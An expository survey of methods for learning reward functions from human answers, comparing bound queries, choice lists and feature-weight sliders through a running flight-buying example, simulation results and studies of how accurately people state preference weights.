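Here *f* is the policy the system chooses, *r* is a reward function consistent with the answers so far, *g* is an alternative policy, and *V*ᵣ is a policy's value under *r*.

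Suppose the assistant has to choose between two nonstop flights, an overnight one at six dollars and a daytime one at eight. It knows only that Alice's overnight penalty is between zero and nine dollars. The overnight flight could turn out to be worse by as much as seven dollars, and the daytime flight by at most two, so the assistant would buy the daytime flight.

The system first asks whether her penalty is at least $4.50. She says no, which leaves a range of $0 to $4.50. Choosing the daytime flight could still leave her two dollars worse off, so the system asks whether her penalty is at least $2.25. She says yes. The daytime flight is now the better purchase for every penalty in the remaining range, so the system can stop, even though her penalty could still be anywhere from $2.25 to $4.50.

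A more common cautious rule, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Suppose the penalty could be anything up to $2.50. Maximin would choose the daytime flight, because it is worth −8 and an overnight flight with a $2.50 penalty is worth −8.5. But if Alice didn't mind flying at night, the daytime flight would waste two dollars. Minimax regret would choose the overnight flight, which is at most 50 cents worse than the daytime flight.

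The system can choose which reward to ask about by multiplying each reward's range by how often it would encounter that reward, either under its current policy or under the alternative that maximizes the regret of that policy. Regan and Boutilier found that this works better than asking about the reward with the widest range. If neither policy ever reaches a situation, learning its reward won't reduce the regret.

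They tested this strategy on random problems and on a system that divides computing resources between servers. In 2011 work, Regan and Boutilier applied the strategy to a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system has to weigh the benefit of finishing a task against delays and intrusive prompts.

| Simulated task | Rewards to learn | Questions asked | Result |
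|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 50 | Fewer than 100 | A policy known to be optimal |
| Dividing computing resources | 900 | About 200 | Regret close to zero |
| Prompting people with dementia | 12 | About 60 | An optimal policy |

In the dementia task, about 12 questions cut the largest possible regret to 20% of its initial level. In the server task, the system asked about 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% when it used maximin. In the random problems, it found a policy that was certain to be optimal while the ranges still had 68% of their original total length. Asking about the widest range each time shrank the ranges to 16% of their original total length but reduced regret more slowly.

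These savings depend on knowing the problem in advance, because rewards the system never asked about may matter in a new environment. Expected information gain doesn't require this knowledge, and researchers still use it to choose questions about rewards. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to choose which demonstrations to request.

### Are bound queries easy to answer?

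Regan and Boutilier argue that answering a yes-or-no question takes less thought than stating a reward. They point out that a system can turn the question into a choice using a standard gamble, in which a person compares a certain outcome with a lottery. To learn whether Alice's penalty is at least $4.50, the system could offer her an overnight flight or a coin toss between two daytime flights, one at the same price as the overnight flight and one costing $9 more. The coin toss adds $4.50 to her fare on average, so if she judges gambles by their average value, she should choose it when her penalty is higher than that.

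*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* objects that bound queries "can be cognitively difficult to answer". It builds on a method from *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (Weng and Zanuttini, 2013), in which the person compares bundles of rewards and never has to give a number. For example, she might have to say whether receiving the first and third rewards once each is as good as receiving the second reward twice.

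The bundles may not be much easier, however. The method builds them from the average number of times a policy would receive each reward, counting later rewards less. A real question could therefore involve 0.9 of one reward and 1.7 of another. Neither side tested its questions on people.

The difficulty of a bound query probably depends on whether the reward has a natural unit. Alice can answer a question about $4.50 by imagining a daytime flight that costs that much more, but a caregiver has no such unit for deciding whether an intrusive prompt is worth at least −7. In the server task, a program supplies the answers, so the difficulty is the computation needed for each one. Regan and Boutilier call for more intuitive questions, including summaries that count the events that matter in each trajectory. They also developed methods for rewards that are sums of separate parts, in *Eliciting Additive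 Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), because such rewards are easier to specify.

Bound queries have another problem in tasks with several steps. They concern the immediate reward of an action, but people may judge the action by what it leads to. A caregiver might rate a prompt highly because it helps someone finish washing their hands, even though the reward function already rewards finishing separately. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. A feature-weight query avoids it if the designer judges whole trajectories.

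The two methods also treat mistakes differently. If Alice wrongly says that her penalty is at least $4.50, the system permanently rules out her true penalty of $3. It might then pay $4 extra for a daytime flight and calculate a maximum regret of zero, even though the purchase leaves her $1 worse off. The likelihood formula in active inverse reward design lowers the probability of her true reward after a mistake but never rules it out, so later answers can correct the mistake.

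In return, a bound query can cover any amount, while the slider can distinguish only penalties that lead to different behaviour in the training environment. A system could even ask for a bound on the penalty for lava before its robot had encountered any, but it would have to describe lava to the designer, and someone would have to know to ask about it.

### Computing cost

The system can finish its planning in advance for discrete queries, but for feature-weight queries it has to plan every time it tries a new set of fixed weights. With one free feature out of 20, the settings in Mindermann and colleagues' simulations imply roughly 7,000 plans per question: 20 features, 40 sets of fixed weights for each feature (20 from random search and 20 from gradient descent), and nine slider positions for each set.

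In their small environments, this took a few seconds per question on one graphics processor, even with the settings that needed the most computation. But if each plan took a minute, a single question would take about five days. Fixing all the other weights at 0 would need much less computation. With one free feature, there would be only 161 reward functions, and the system could plan for all of them before the designer arrived, but it would lose the benefit of choosing the fixed weights.

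Minimax regret also takes a lot of computation. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large problem. Regan and Boutilier used an approximation whose average error was well below 10%, and each calculation in the server task took less than three seconds. For the dementia task, they kept fewer than 5% of the potentially optimal policies in memory, so that each calculation took at most a second. They assumed the person would take ten seconds to answer and used that time to replace policies that her earlier answers had ruled out. Without these replacements, the largest possible regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial level.

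Liampas left feature-weight queries out of his experiments because of "performance issues". He later explains that he didn't have enough computing power to run the more computationally demanding ways of selecting questions. His method would also have multiplied the computation, because it plans in every environment in a batch. With ten environments, a question with one free feature would require about 70,000 plans at Mindermann and colleagues' settings.

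## What the simulated comparison found

Mindermann and colleagues used two small simulated tasks to compare choosing from a list with setting feature weights. Simulation let them check the learned reward against the true one.

In the flight task, the assistant buys one of 100 flights. Each flight has 20 features, drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward gives each feature a weight between −9 and 9. In the grid world, a robot moves for 20 steps on a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects. Its features are its distances to the objects, and the weights act as temperatures, so the robot should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones.

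Each run had 20 questions, all about one training environment. After each question, the agent planned in 100 new environments using the average reward under its belief, and Mindermann and colleagues measured its regret. The new environments had different flights, or the same objects in different places. The results are averages over 100 runs.

In most experiments, the system started with a million equally likely candidates for the true reward, one of which was correct. Finding it takes about 20 bits of information. For 20 weights, a million candidates is as coarse as a grid with two levels per weight. The researchers report that the system often recovered the true reward completely, but this means it found the right candidate in a finite set, which is much easier than measuring 20 weights precisely.

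### A designer who rarely makes mistakes

The simulated designer followed the choice formula with a β of 0.5, and the system assumed the same value. That β made Alice unreliable in the earlier examples because her flights differed by only a few dollars. Rewards are much more spread out in the simulated flight task, where the difference between two random flights has a standard deviation of about 33 units, so the designer picks the better one about 97% of the time.

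The table compares her estimated error rates for lists of random flights with the invented rates used earlier to illustrate how people might do. The earlier formula for imperfect answers gives both gains.

| Options | Simulated designer's error rate | Gain | Earlier illustrative error rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.8 bits | 5% | 0.7 bits |
| 5 | 7% | 1.8 bits | 20% | 1.2 bits |
| 10 | 9% | 2.6 bits | 40% | 1.1 bits |

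In the grid world, rewards add up over 20 steps, so differences are larger and mistakes should be even rarer. By comparison, experts who compared pairs of research reports had an implied error rate of 17%, based on how often they agreed with each other.

The simulation also gave the system the exact value of β, the designer's reliability. Mindermann and colleagues warn that β may need tuning in a real application. If the assumed value is too low, the system learns slowly, and if it is too high, the system can overfit by treating the designer's mistakes as preferences.

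### Why short lists overtake long ones

The researchers first tested whether the system learns more from several small questions than from one large one. They used random lists of two, ten and 50 reward functions and compared them with full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from all the proxies at once. To keep the computation for the full version manageable, they limited both the proxies and the candidate true rewards to 10,000. They also asked the full question 20 times, although a designer would normally answer it once.

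After the first question, longer lists gave lower regret. But shorter lists did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and in the flight task they reduced regret and uncertainty to nearly zero.

This is partly because the designer's choice can lead to only 100 different flights, however many proxies are available. Naming the best flight therefore provides at most 6.6 bits of information, while finding the right candidate among 10,000 takes 13.3. A designer who rarely errs will give practically the same answer each time, so repeating the question adds almost nothing. Full inverse reward design stops about halfway, with roughly 100 candidates left that all favour the same flight.

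Pairs avoid this limit, but even with perfect questions and answers, they would take 14 questions to identify the true reward. Five answers about pairs provide at most five bits, so the lists that overtook the full question that early were probably the longer ones.

Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a system could start with large lists and move to smaller ones. They didn't test this order, which would put the hardest question first, when the designer knows the environment least.

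### What the choice of questions adds

The next experiment used lists of five, with a million candidate rewards. The greedy lists, which matched the best of 10,000 random ones, did much better than lists picked at random, and their advantage grew during the run. According to the researchers, this is because a random list is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains near the end.

The simulations compared three ways of building a feature-weight query with one free feature. The first picked the free feature at random and the second picked it by information gain, both with all the fixed weights set to 0. The third picked the feature by information gain and also optimised the fixed weights. Each method gave better results than the one before, but the second was good enough and took much less computation than the third.

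Choosing which feature to ask about probably helps partly because it avoids repeating questions. If the random version picks from all 20 features each time, 20 questions cover only about 13 of them. When all the other weights are 0, repeating a feature gives the designer the same choice, and she will usually answer it the same way.

That choice is also very limited. The slider has nine positions, but the assistant buys the flight with the highest value on the free feature at every positive setting and the flight with the lowest value at every negative setting. At 0, it buys a flight at random.

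With non-zero fixed weights, the assistant can also choose other flights. The system first draws these weights from the same bell-shaped distribution as the flight features. With weights of that size, an assistant that always buys its top choice will buy about four different flights out of 100, on average, as the slider moves from −9 to 9. The system can then search for weights that make comparing those flights more informative.

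### Learning a non-linear reward from linear questions

Alice's reward might not be a weighted sum of simple features. Suppose she minds an overnight leg only when the flight has a stop, because she would have to wait in an airport at night. Her true reward then includes a penalty on the product of the two features, called an interaction.

The system can still learn about this from linear options because the update depends only on the behaviour each option produces. A linear reward function selects a flight, and the system can then score that flight under each candidate true reward, including any interactions in that reward.

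Mindermann and colleagues tested this with quadratic true rewards, which also put weights on products of features (210 products for 20 features, counting squares). The queries contained only linear rewards. Feature-weight queries that the system selected still worked well, and did better than random queries and full inverse reward design. When the system wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty became low but its regret in new environments was high.

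Alice's case shows how this can happen. Suppose her three-dollar overnight penalty applies only to flights with a stop. The system considers only two linear candidates, one with a three-dollar penalty on every overnight flight and one with no penalty. It keeps asking about the six- and eight-dollar flights, which both have a stop. Her answers favour the first candidate, and the system becomes almost certain of it. On the new list, where both flights are nonstop, it buys the daytime flight for eight dollars. Alice would have preferred the overnight flight for six, so she loses two dollars.

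If the system had included the correct candidate from the start, it could not have distinguished that candidate from the general overnight penalty, because both predict the same answers. With equal probabilities on the two, its average penalty for a nonstop overnight flight would be $1.50, less than the $2 saving, so it would buy the right flight. To distinguish the two candidates, it would need a training list with two nonstop flights, and linear options would be enough to ask about them.

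This experiment supports the idea that simple questions can be used to learn complicated rewards, but the learning problem was easier than "quadratic" suggests. Finding one candidate in a million takes 20 bits of information, whether each candidate has 20 weights or 230. The candidates also included the correct reward. The researchers suggest learning from pixels as a possible use, but that would first require a set of candidates that included something close to what the designer wants.

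### Sliders against lists

The researchers compared the two kinds of question by cumulative test regret, the sum of the regrets after each of the 20 questions. Methods that learn quickly do well on this measure, but it can hide differences in their final regret. A method with a regret of 4 after each of the first five questions and 0 from then on has a total of 20, the same as a method that never finds the right behaviour and has a regret of 1 after every question.

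Each type of question used its best selection method. One version of the paper reports the comparison for linear true rewards, with groceries in place of flights but the same underlying task. There, lists of up to ten had substantially lower cumulative regret than shorter ones. Mindermann and colleagues describe the results for sliders by the length of list that they matched:

| Question | Flight or grocery task | Grid world |
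|---|---|---|
| One free feature | Matches a list of five | Matches a list of ten |
| Two free features | Matches a list of ten | Little better than one free feature |

The other version of the paper repeats the comparison with non-linear true rewards. Longer lists again led to much lower cumulative regret, and Mindermann and colleagues again found feature-weight queries effective with a single free feature.

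Sliders often do well per question in these results, but less well per option. In the flight task, the nine positions of one slider did only as well as a list of five options, and the 25 combinations of two sliders did only as well as a list of ten. In the grid world, nine slider positions matched ten separate options. Sliders did not clearly get more out of each option than lists did in any of these three comparisons.

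Duplicate behaviours are a likely reason. If a slider produces about four distinct flights, it should do roughly as well as a list of four or five, which is what the researchers found. The grid world offers more variety, because changing one weight can alter the robot's route as well as its destination. That may be why one slider did better there.

The simulated advantage of sliders therefore depends on the assumption that people can set one slider more easily or more accurately than they can choose among five or ten separate reward functions. This is plausible because a slider puts its options in order, so the designer can search in one direction and stop when the behaviour gets worse. But the simulated designer gained nothing from that order, because the formula compared all the positions.

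### A later test with lists

Liampas's experiments partly check the results for lists, but they are not an independent replication because he used and modified part of the original code. He tested lists of five reward functions in a 12-by-12 grid. Unlike in the original runs, he chose each list by starting with random reward functions and adjusting their weights by gradient descent. With one training environment, he needed about 50 questions, compared with 20 in the original runs, possibly because of this different selection method. He notes that the original paper's other selection methods work better.

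His results with several environments per batch suggest that using a single environment was a bigger limitation than the form of the question. The system found the true reward after 10 to 30 separate answers, depending on the number and size of the batches. When the simulated designer gave one answer for a whole batch, the belief never settled on a single reward function.

In another test, each new batch of environments introduced features that had been zero in all previous batches, like the lava in the earlier example. With five environments and two questions per batch, the agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. Questions about new environments can therefore teach a system about features that no question about the old ones could reveal. But Liampas tested only lists, so his results don't show whether sliders or lists are better.

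### How the assumptions affect the comparison

The simulated designer applies the same β to every question, which favours long lists. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it unrealistic to assume that longer lists don't make answers worse. A list of ten provides about 40% more information than a list of five at the simulated error rates in the table above, but slightly less at the illustrative rates. Using the same β also favours two sliders over one, because a person who adjusts two weights together has more combinations to try and may settle for one that is good but not the best.

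Counting questions instead of minutes also favours the type of question that takes longest to answer. To choose from a list of ten in the grid world, the designer has to inspect ten routes. Setting a slider might take more or less time than that, depending on how long the designer spends adjusting it.

The selection methods also gave sliders an advantage. The system built its lists from a fixed pool of 100 reward functions, but it could choose any fixed weights for a slider. Late in a run, when only a few similar candidates are left, the pool may not contain the pair that would best separate them. A larger pool, or a new one drawn partway through, would make the comparison fairer.

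The true rewards probably favour lists. Their weights are spread evenly between −9 and 9, so on average only about two of the 20 are within one unit of zero. Nearly every feature therefore matters, and a system that lets the designer set one weight at a time can cover each feature only once in 20 questions. If the designer cared about only three features and the system had identified them, it could use several questions on each. Lists would also benefit from knowing which features matter, but probably by less, since each option already combines all the weights.

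Drawing the features independently makes learning easier for both kinds of question. With 100 flights, high and low values of every feature appear in many combinations, so the training environment contains evidence about every weight. Real features often vary together. If every overnight flight on Alice's list also had a stop, and every daytime flight were nonstop, neither a list nor a slider could separate her penalty for overnight flights from her penalty for stops.

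But independent features also remove much of the reason to expect people to find sliders easier. When the slider moves the assistant from one flight to another, the new flight differs from the old one on all 20 features, just as two flights on a list would. The simulated designer adds up 20 differences without difficulty, but a person would find the comparison hard with either kind of question. The slider's effect would be easier to judge in a task where a higher weight on distance from people mainly makes a robot keep further away. A study with real designers should therefore use a task like that, and it should include comparisons of trajectories, which these experiments left out. Mindermann and colleagues argue that questions about reward functions can be more efficient than questions about trajectories, but they list this as something to test.

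The simulation also favours sliders by leaving out mistakes specific to numbers. The simulated designer might choose a slightly worse flight, but she never misreads the units, rounds to a familiar value or moves the slider too far. In the flight task, setting a slider one position off, out of nine, would change the purchase about a third of the time, and the new flight could be much worse. The choice formula gives such a large mistake almost no probability, so a system that relied on it would treat the slip as strong evidence of what the designer wants.

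## How accurately people state weights

The simulations left out the mistakes people make with numbers, so the evidence has to come from studies of people. Most of these studies are from market research and from decision analysis, a field that helps people compare options by weighting their features and adding up the results. A few involved reinforcement learning practitioners or people training robots.

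### One weight with two meanings

Suppose Alice's assistant considers only price and waiting time, and asks how important each one is. She answers 60% for price and 40% for waiting. To use these numbers, the assistant needs to know what ranges of prices and waits she was thinking of.

On her usual list, prices run from six to eight dollars and waits from zero to four hours. If 60 points cover the two-dollar range, each dollar is worth 30 points. If 40 points cover the four hours, each hour is worth ten. The assistant will therefore pay up to 33 cents to save an hour, and that happens to be what an hour is worth to Alice. In general, with *w* for a stated weight and *R* for the range it covers, the price of one unit of feature *i* is

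$$\frac{w_i / R_i}{w_{\text{price}} / R_{\text{price}}}$$

In the holiday season, prices range from $6 to $16 while waits stay the same. If Alice gives the same answer, the assistant will pay five times as much for each hour of waiting it saves.

| | Usual list | Holiday list |
|---|---|---|
| Range of prices | $2 | $10 |
| Range of waits | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Points per dollar, with 60% on price | 30 | 6 |
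| Points per hour, with 40% on waiting | 10 | 10 |
| What the assistant pays to save an hour | $0.33 | $1.67 |
| Weight on price that matches Alice's trade-off | 60% | 88% |

If one holiday flight costs four dollars more than another and saves three hours, the assistant values those hours at five dollars and buys the more expensive flight. The hours are worth only one dollar to Alice, so she ends up three dollars worse off.

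Someone setting weights to choose a flight would have to raise the weight on price as the range of prices grew to get the right flight. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments on whether people do this. When people stated importance weights directly, their weights did not change with the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested two methods of getting weights, and people adjusted less than the theory requires with both. The shortfall was smaller with a regression procedure, which estimates the weights statistically, than when people were asked for ratios.

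Across experiments of this kind, estimates of how much people adjust range from almost nothing to about three quarters of the right amount. If Alice made a third of the right adjustment, she would put 69% of the weight on price in the holiday season, and the assistant would pay $1.10 to save an hour, which is still more than three times the right amount.

Experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggested a more charitable explanation, that people have a plausible range in mind when they state a weight and see no reason to change it when an experimenter alters the options. If so, Alice's 60% is meaningful for the range she has in mind, and the assistant's mistake is to apply it to a different one. But in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights*, weights based on an intuitive range were no better than weights stated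 for other ranges, so relying on the range people find natural may not give a system better weights.

The weights in a reward function usually apply to one unit of each feature, so the range doesn't appear in the formula. If a developer rescales the features to run from 0 to 1, each weight becomes the value of the whole range, and the range matters again. If the developer then rescales the features for a new environment, the same weights express different trade-offs. A designer who works with unscaled features can make a similar mistake by giving price the largest weight because it is "the most important thing", regardless of whether the system measures it in dollars or cents.

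### Asking about the whole swing

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. It works like this for Alice's holiday list:

1. She imagines the worst flight the ranges allow, which costs 16 dollars and has a four-hour wait.
2. She chooses the one improvement she would most like to make. She can cut the price to six dollars or the wait to zero, and she picks the price. That swing gets 100 points.
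3. She says how much the other swing is worth by comparison. Removing the wait is worth $1.33 to her and the cut in price is worth ten dollars, so she should answer about 13.
4. The system divides each number by its range, which gives ten points per dollar and 3.3 per hour. An hour comes out at 33 cents.

On the usual list, she would give the wait 67 points instead of 13, because the price cut is now worth only two dollars. The two answers look very different but imply the same trade-off.

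With this method, Alice doesn't have to adjust an abstract "importance" to a range that nobody has mentioned. But she still has to pay attention to the endpoints, and could answer 67 both times out of habit. A system can make the endpoints harder to ignore by showing them. For a robot that carries coffee past a laptop, it could play clips of the closest and widest paths, then have her rate how much the difference matters.

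Swing weighting also needs endpoints that the system will encounter in use. If a robot later works in a room where it can stay much further from people, the designer has valued each centimetre only within the old range. Extending that value to the new room assumes that the tenth centimetre of distance matters as much as the hundredth.

### Dividing a feature into parts

Decision analysts also describe a splitting bias, in which people give a feature more total weight when it is divided into parts. This can happen simply because people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

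Suppose Alice divides 100 points between price, stops and overnight legs, and the prices on her list vary by two dollars. She would pay five dollars to avoid a stop and three to avoid an overnight leg, so the correct shares are 50 for stops, 30 for overnight legs and 20 for price. If her answer is halfway between these shares and an equal split, she gives overnight legs about 32 points and price about 27. The system then calculates that she would pay $2.38 to avoid an overnight leg, instead of three dollars.

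Now suppose the list replaces "overnight" with "lost sleep" and "arriving tired", each worth half of Alice's three dollars. With four features, an equal share is 25 points. Alice gives the two new features 20 points each and price 22.5, so the system calculates an overnight penalty of $3.56. The penalty is half again as large as before, although her wishes haven't changed.

Reward designers could easily run into this. A language model that drafts the list of features may include two names for the same concern, and an engineer may add a second measurement because the first was noisy. Questions that trade one feature against price don't depend on how many other features are on the list. But Alice might still say "three dollars" for each half of a split feature, so it would help to show her overlapping features together and ask what they are worth as a group.

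### How rough the weights can be

An old argument in decision research is that rough weights often decide nearly as well as exact ones. The simulated flight task shows when that is true. Suppose a system knows the sign of every weight but not its size, and gives all 20 features the same size. If features vary independently and by the same amount, its scores have a correlation with the true scores of

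$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of the true sizes divided by their average. For two random flights, the system then prefers the same one as the designer with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In the simulation, the true weights were spread evenly between −9 and 9, so *c* is 0.58 and ρ is about 0.87.

| What the system knows about the 20 weights | Correlation with the true scores | Chance of preferring the better of two random flights |
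|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.87 | 83% |
| Signs and the order of their sizes | 0.99 | 95% |

For the second row, the system puts the sizes in the right order and spaces them evenly. Most of the remaining mistakes would be in comparing flights that are almost equally good. So a designer who can rank the features gives the system most of what it needs to compare two flights, without stating any weight accurately.

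The result depends on how unequal the weights are. If only three of the 20 features matter, and they matter equally, a system that puts equal weight on all 20 will pick the better flight only 63% of the time. A system that put equal weight on those three and ignored the rest would always pick the better flight, so rough weights are safe only after the irrelevant features have been removed.

Stated weights also do less well when good features come with bad ones. When features are independent, some flights are often better than the rest on nearly everything, and any sensible weights will pick those. But if every cheap flight has a long wait, the choice depends on the exact trade-off between price and waiting time.

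### Stated weights against inferred ones

Market researchers have two ways of finding out how much people value each feature of a product. In self-explication, people state the weights themselves. In conjoint analysis, they choose or rate whole products or parts of products, and researchers use a statistical model to infer the weights. Similarly, a system can ask Alice to state a weight or to choose between flights.

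Conjoint analysis became the standard method, with perhaps more than 1,000 commercial uses a year in the 1990s. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2000), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, attribute its popularity partly to a belief that it is more valid than asking people directly (self-explication). They point out that empirical studies have often failed to find this advantage. Without it, they argue, conjoint analysis is hard to justify, because self-explication takes less time and money.

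Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, ran two experiments that show how much depends on the way one asks for the weights. They started from two known weaknesses. When people rate each feature's importance separately, they tend to call everything important. When they divide 100 points between features, they have to make trade-offs, but the task becomes very hard with ten or more features. Netzer and Srinivasan broke it into smaller pieces:

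1. The person rates how desirable each level of each feature is, such as a battery that lasts for 150 pictures or 600.
2. She ranks the features by how valuable it would be to go from her least preferred level to her most preferred one. This is a swing question.
3. She sees two of these improvements and divides 100 points between them with a slider. The computer picks each pair to settle the largest remaining uncertainty about the weights.
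4. A regression turns the answers into weights. A split of 75 to 25, for example, means that one improvement is worth three times as much as the other.

In the first experiment, 151 people, mostly students, considered digital cameras with 12 features. Everyone first ranked two sets of four cameras. A third of them then used the new method, while the others rated each feature's importance and then answered 21 questions about pairs of partly described cameras. One of two established programs used these answers to adjust the weights. The experiment tested whether the weights could predict each person's favourite in each set, which guessing would get right 25% of the time. A second experiment, with 189 people and laptops with 14 features, repeated part of the comparison.

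| Source of the weights | Cameras: favourites predicted | Laptops: favourites predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, by ranking and then splitting points between chosen pairs | 61% | 54% |
| Stated, by splitting points between a fixed set of pairs, without ranking | not tested | 46% |
| Stated, by separate importance ratings | 45% | not reported |
| Importance ratings plus comparisons of products (adaptive conjoint analysis) | 40% | 46% |
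| Importance ratings plus comparisons of products (fast polyhedral method) | 44% | not tested |

The new method beat every alternative in its column of the table by a statistically significant margin. But for the choice between lists and numbers, it matters more that the 21 product comparisons didn't improve on the plain ratings that came before them. Netzer and Srinivasan note that Srinivasan and Park found much the same in 1997.

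The plain ratings probably did poorly because their weights differed too little. On average, *c* was 0.40 for the ratings and 0.85 for the new method. By the formula above, scores based on the ratings would have a correlation of 0.93 with scores from equal weights, so the ratings added little beyond the information that every feature counts. The new method slightly exaggerated the differences between weights. Its predictions were best after the researchers compressed these differences, turning a ratio of ten to one into a ratio between five to one and a little over six to one.

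Much of the method's accuracy came from the ranking alone. With the ranking and a single split of points between the most and least important features, it predicted 52% of the favourites. Accuracy rose to 61% with five questions and peaked at 64% with 13, then fell, possibly because people were getting tired. This fits the calculation for the flight task, where the order of the weights mattered far more than their exact sizes.

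These results don't show whether stated weights are better than inferred ones. Netzer and Srinivasan tested their own method against hybrids that began with stated ratings. In the laptop experiment, their method's lead over adaptive conjoint analysis shrank to 55% against 51%, and was no longer significant, when they used a statistical technique that pools information across respondents. They also left out choice-based conjoint analysis, which is the marketing version of a choice experiment and the method most similar to a discrete query. They considered it unsuitable for so many features because people struggle to take them all in, and suggested testing a version that describes each product only partly.

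*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products* (Park, Ding and Rao, 2007) presents a method that predicted better than standard self-explication. As Netzer and Srinivasan describe it, each person receives a product and can then upgrade it one feature at a time, under rules that give her a reason to answer honestly. Each question is about a single feature, as in self-explication, but her answers are decisions with consequences. A system would do something similar if it asked Alice whether to spend three dollars of her own money on a daytime flight.

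People may also need to reflect on their preferences before they can state them. Hauser, Dong and Ding, in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, argue for first giving consumers tasks that encourage this reflection. The first step of Netzer and Srinivasan's method has the same effect, since people rate every level of every feature before they weigh one feature against another.

The shoppers had two advantages over most reward designers. They already had experience with cameras and laptops, and each feature came with a short list of levels they could picture. Few people can picture a robot's path becoming 20% smoother as clearly.

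### Practitioners setting reward weights

When *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* appeared in 2021, its researchers knew of no study of the effects of tuning rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two risks, overfitting and invalid task specifications. The earlier remark that even four weights can be hard to set is based on this work. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a later experiment with eight weights.

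Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, designed a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They set weights on eight features, and the right weights differ greatly in scale. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs, with descriptions and code for the features, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

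After every change, all the participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip, so they could check whether the expert's favourite scored highest. Six of them also saw the alignment score, the single number that Muslimani and colleagues had tested on people choosing between finished reward functions. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward function and counted how often the agents landed on the pad.

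| | Rewards of each clip only (5 people) | Rewards and alignment score (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average landing success | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of weight changes | 50 | 44 |

In the first group, one person's reward function must have succeeded almost every time and the other four people's almost never, since five results can't otherwise have both an average and a standard error of 20%. All five were trained practitioners who knew the features, saw the expert's preferences and made about 50 attempts each. A designer would normally train agents along the way, but these five did not, so they worked from clips the expert had already judged and never saw the behaviour their own weights produced.

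The score helped significantly and lowered the reported workload by about 30%. A randomly chosen member of the second group did better than a randomly chosen member of the first about 82% of the time. The study was small, and a success rate of 63% still leaves many failures. The score mostly condensed information that the first group already had, so they seem to have lacked a quick way to tell whether changing one of eight weights had made things better or worse overall.

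The shoppers' results look much better than the practitioners', but small errors in the weights mattered less in the shoppers' task. If a shopper's weights are slightly wrong, the prediction fails only for cameras she found about equally good. A trained agent searches for whatever earns the most reward, so a small error in one weight can make hovering above the pad earn more than landing on it.

### Sliders that measure how much

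A slider can also collect a number without asking for a weight. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories with a slider between them. A person moves it towards the one she prefers, and further if she prefers it strongly. In their model, the slider's position for trajectories *P* and *Q* is

$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

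limited to values between −1 and 1. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories, and α is the fraction of that difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Some people go to the end for a moderate preference, so the system estimates α for each person along with the weights.

A choice between *P* and *Q* shows only which is better. If the person sets the slider somewhere between its ends and makes no errors, its position also gives the size of the difference, so the system can rule out many more reward functions. In simulations of a driving task with ten features, the weights learned from 20 slider answers had a similarity of 0.86 to the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. With 20 three-way answers (prefer *P*, prefer *Q* or about equal), the similarity was 0.77. The questions in both cases were selected by information gain, but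 sliders also did better when the questions were random.

The researchers then asked people to train a robot arm to serve a drink. The first study had 18 participants and the second had 14, and each participant answered ten slider questions and ten three-way choices. The system that learned from sliders was significantly better at predicting ten further answers, but this test probably favoured it somewhat because those answers were also slider positions. Participants also watched the trajectory each method had learned, and their ratings did not differ significantly. They found the three-way choice slightly easier than the slider and no less expressive.

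People's answers were also much noisier than the simulated users'. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the error to 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. The slider runs from −1 to 1, so 0.35 is more than a sixth of its length. At this level of noise, if every strength of preference is equally likely, a slider answer gives about 0.9 bits of information and a three-way answer about 0.7. The noise removes most of the information the slider could add by having 21 positions instead of three.

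The formula for the slider also contains a range, δ. Alice's three flights are worth −14, −10 and −13, so δ is 4. If α is 1, she should put the slider at 0.75 when she compares the seven- and eight-dollar flights. Adding a flight worth −30 to the list raises δ to 20, so she should then put the slider at 0.15 for the same two flights. The experiments on importance weights suggest that people don't adjust nearly this much. As long as the set of trajectories stays the same, the estimate of α can compensate for the error, but a system that moves to a new environment would have to estimate α again.

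### When to rely on the number

The evidence supports asking for numbers about two features at a time. Netzer and Srinivasan's participants gave consistent answers when they split points between two improvements, and only about 11% of those answers contradicted their earlier rankings. The practitioners who had to set eight weights without a score to guide them mostly failed. A feature-weight query with one free feature is like the two-feature task if the designer is weighing that feature against one other, such as price. If moving the slider changes the behaviour in many ways at once, she faces the harder task of weighing many features together.

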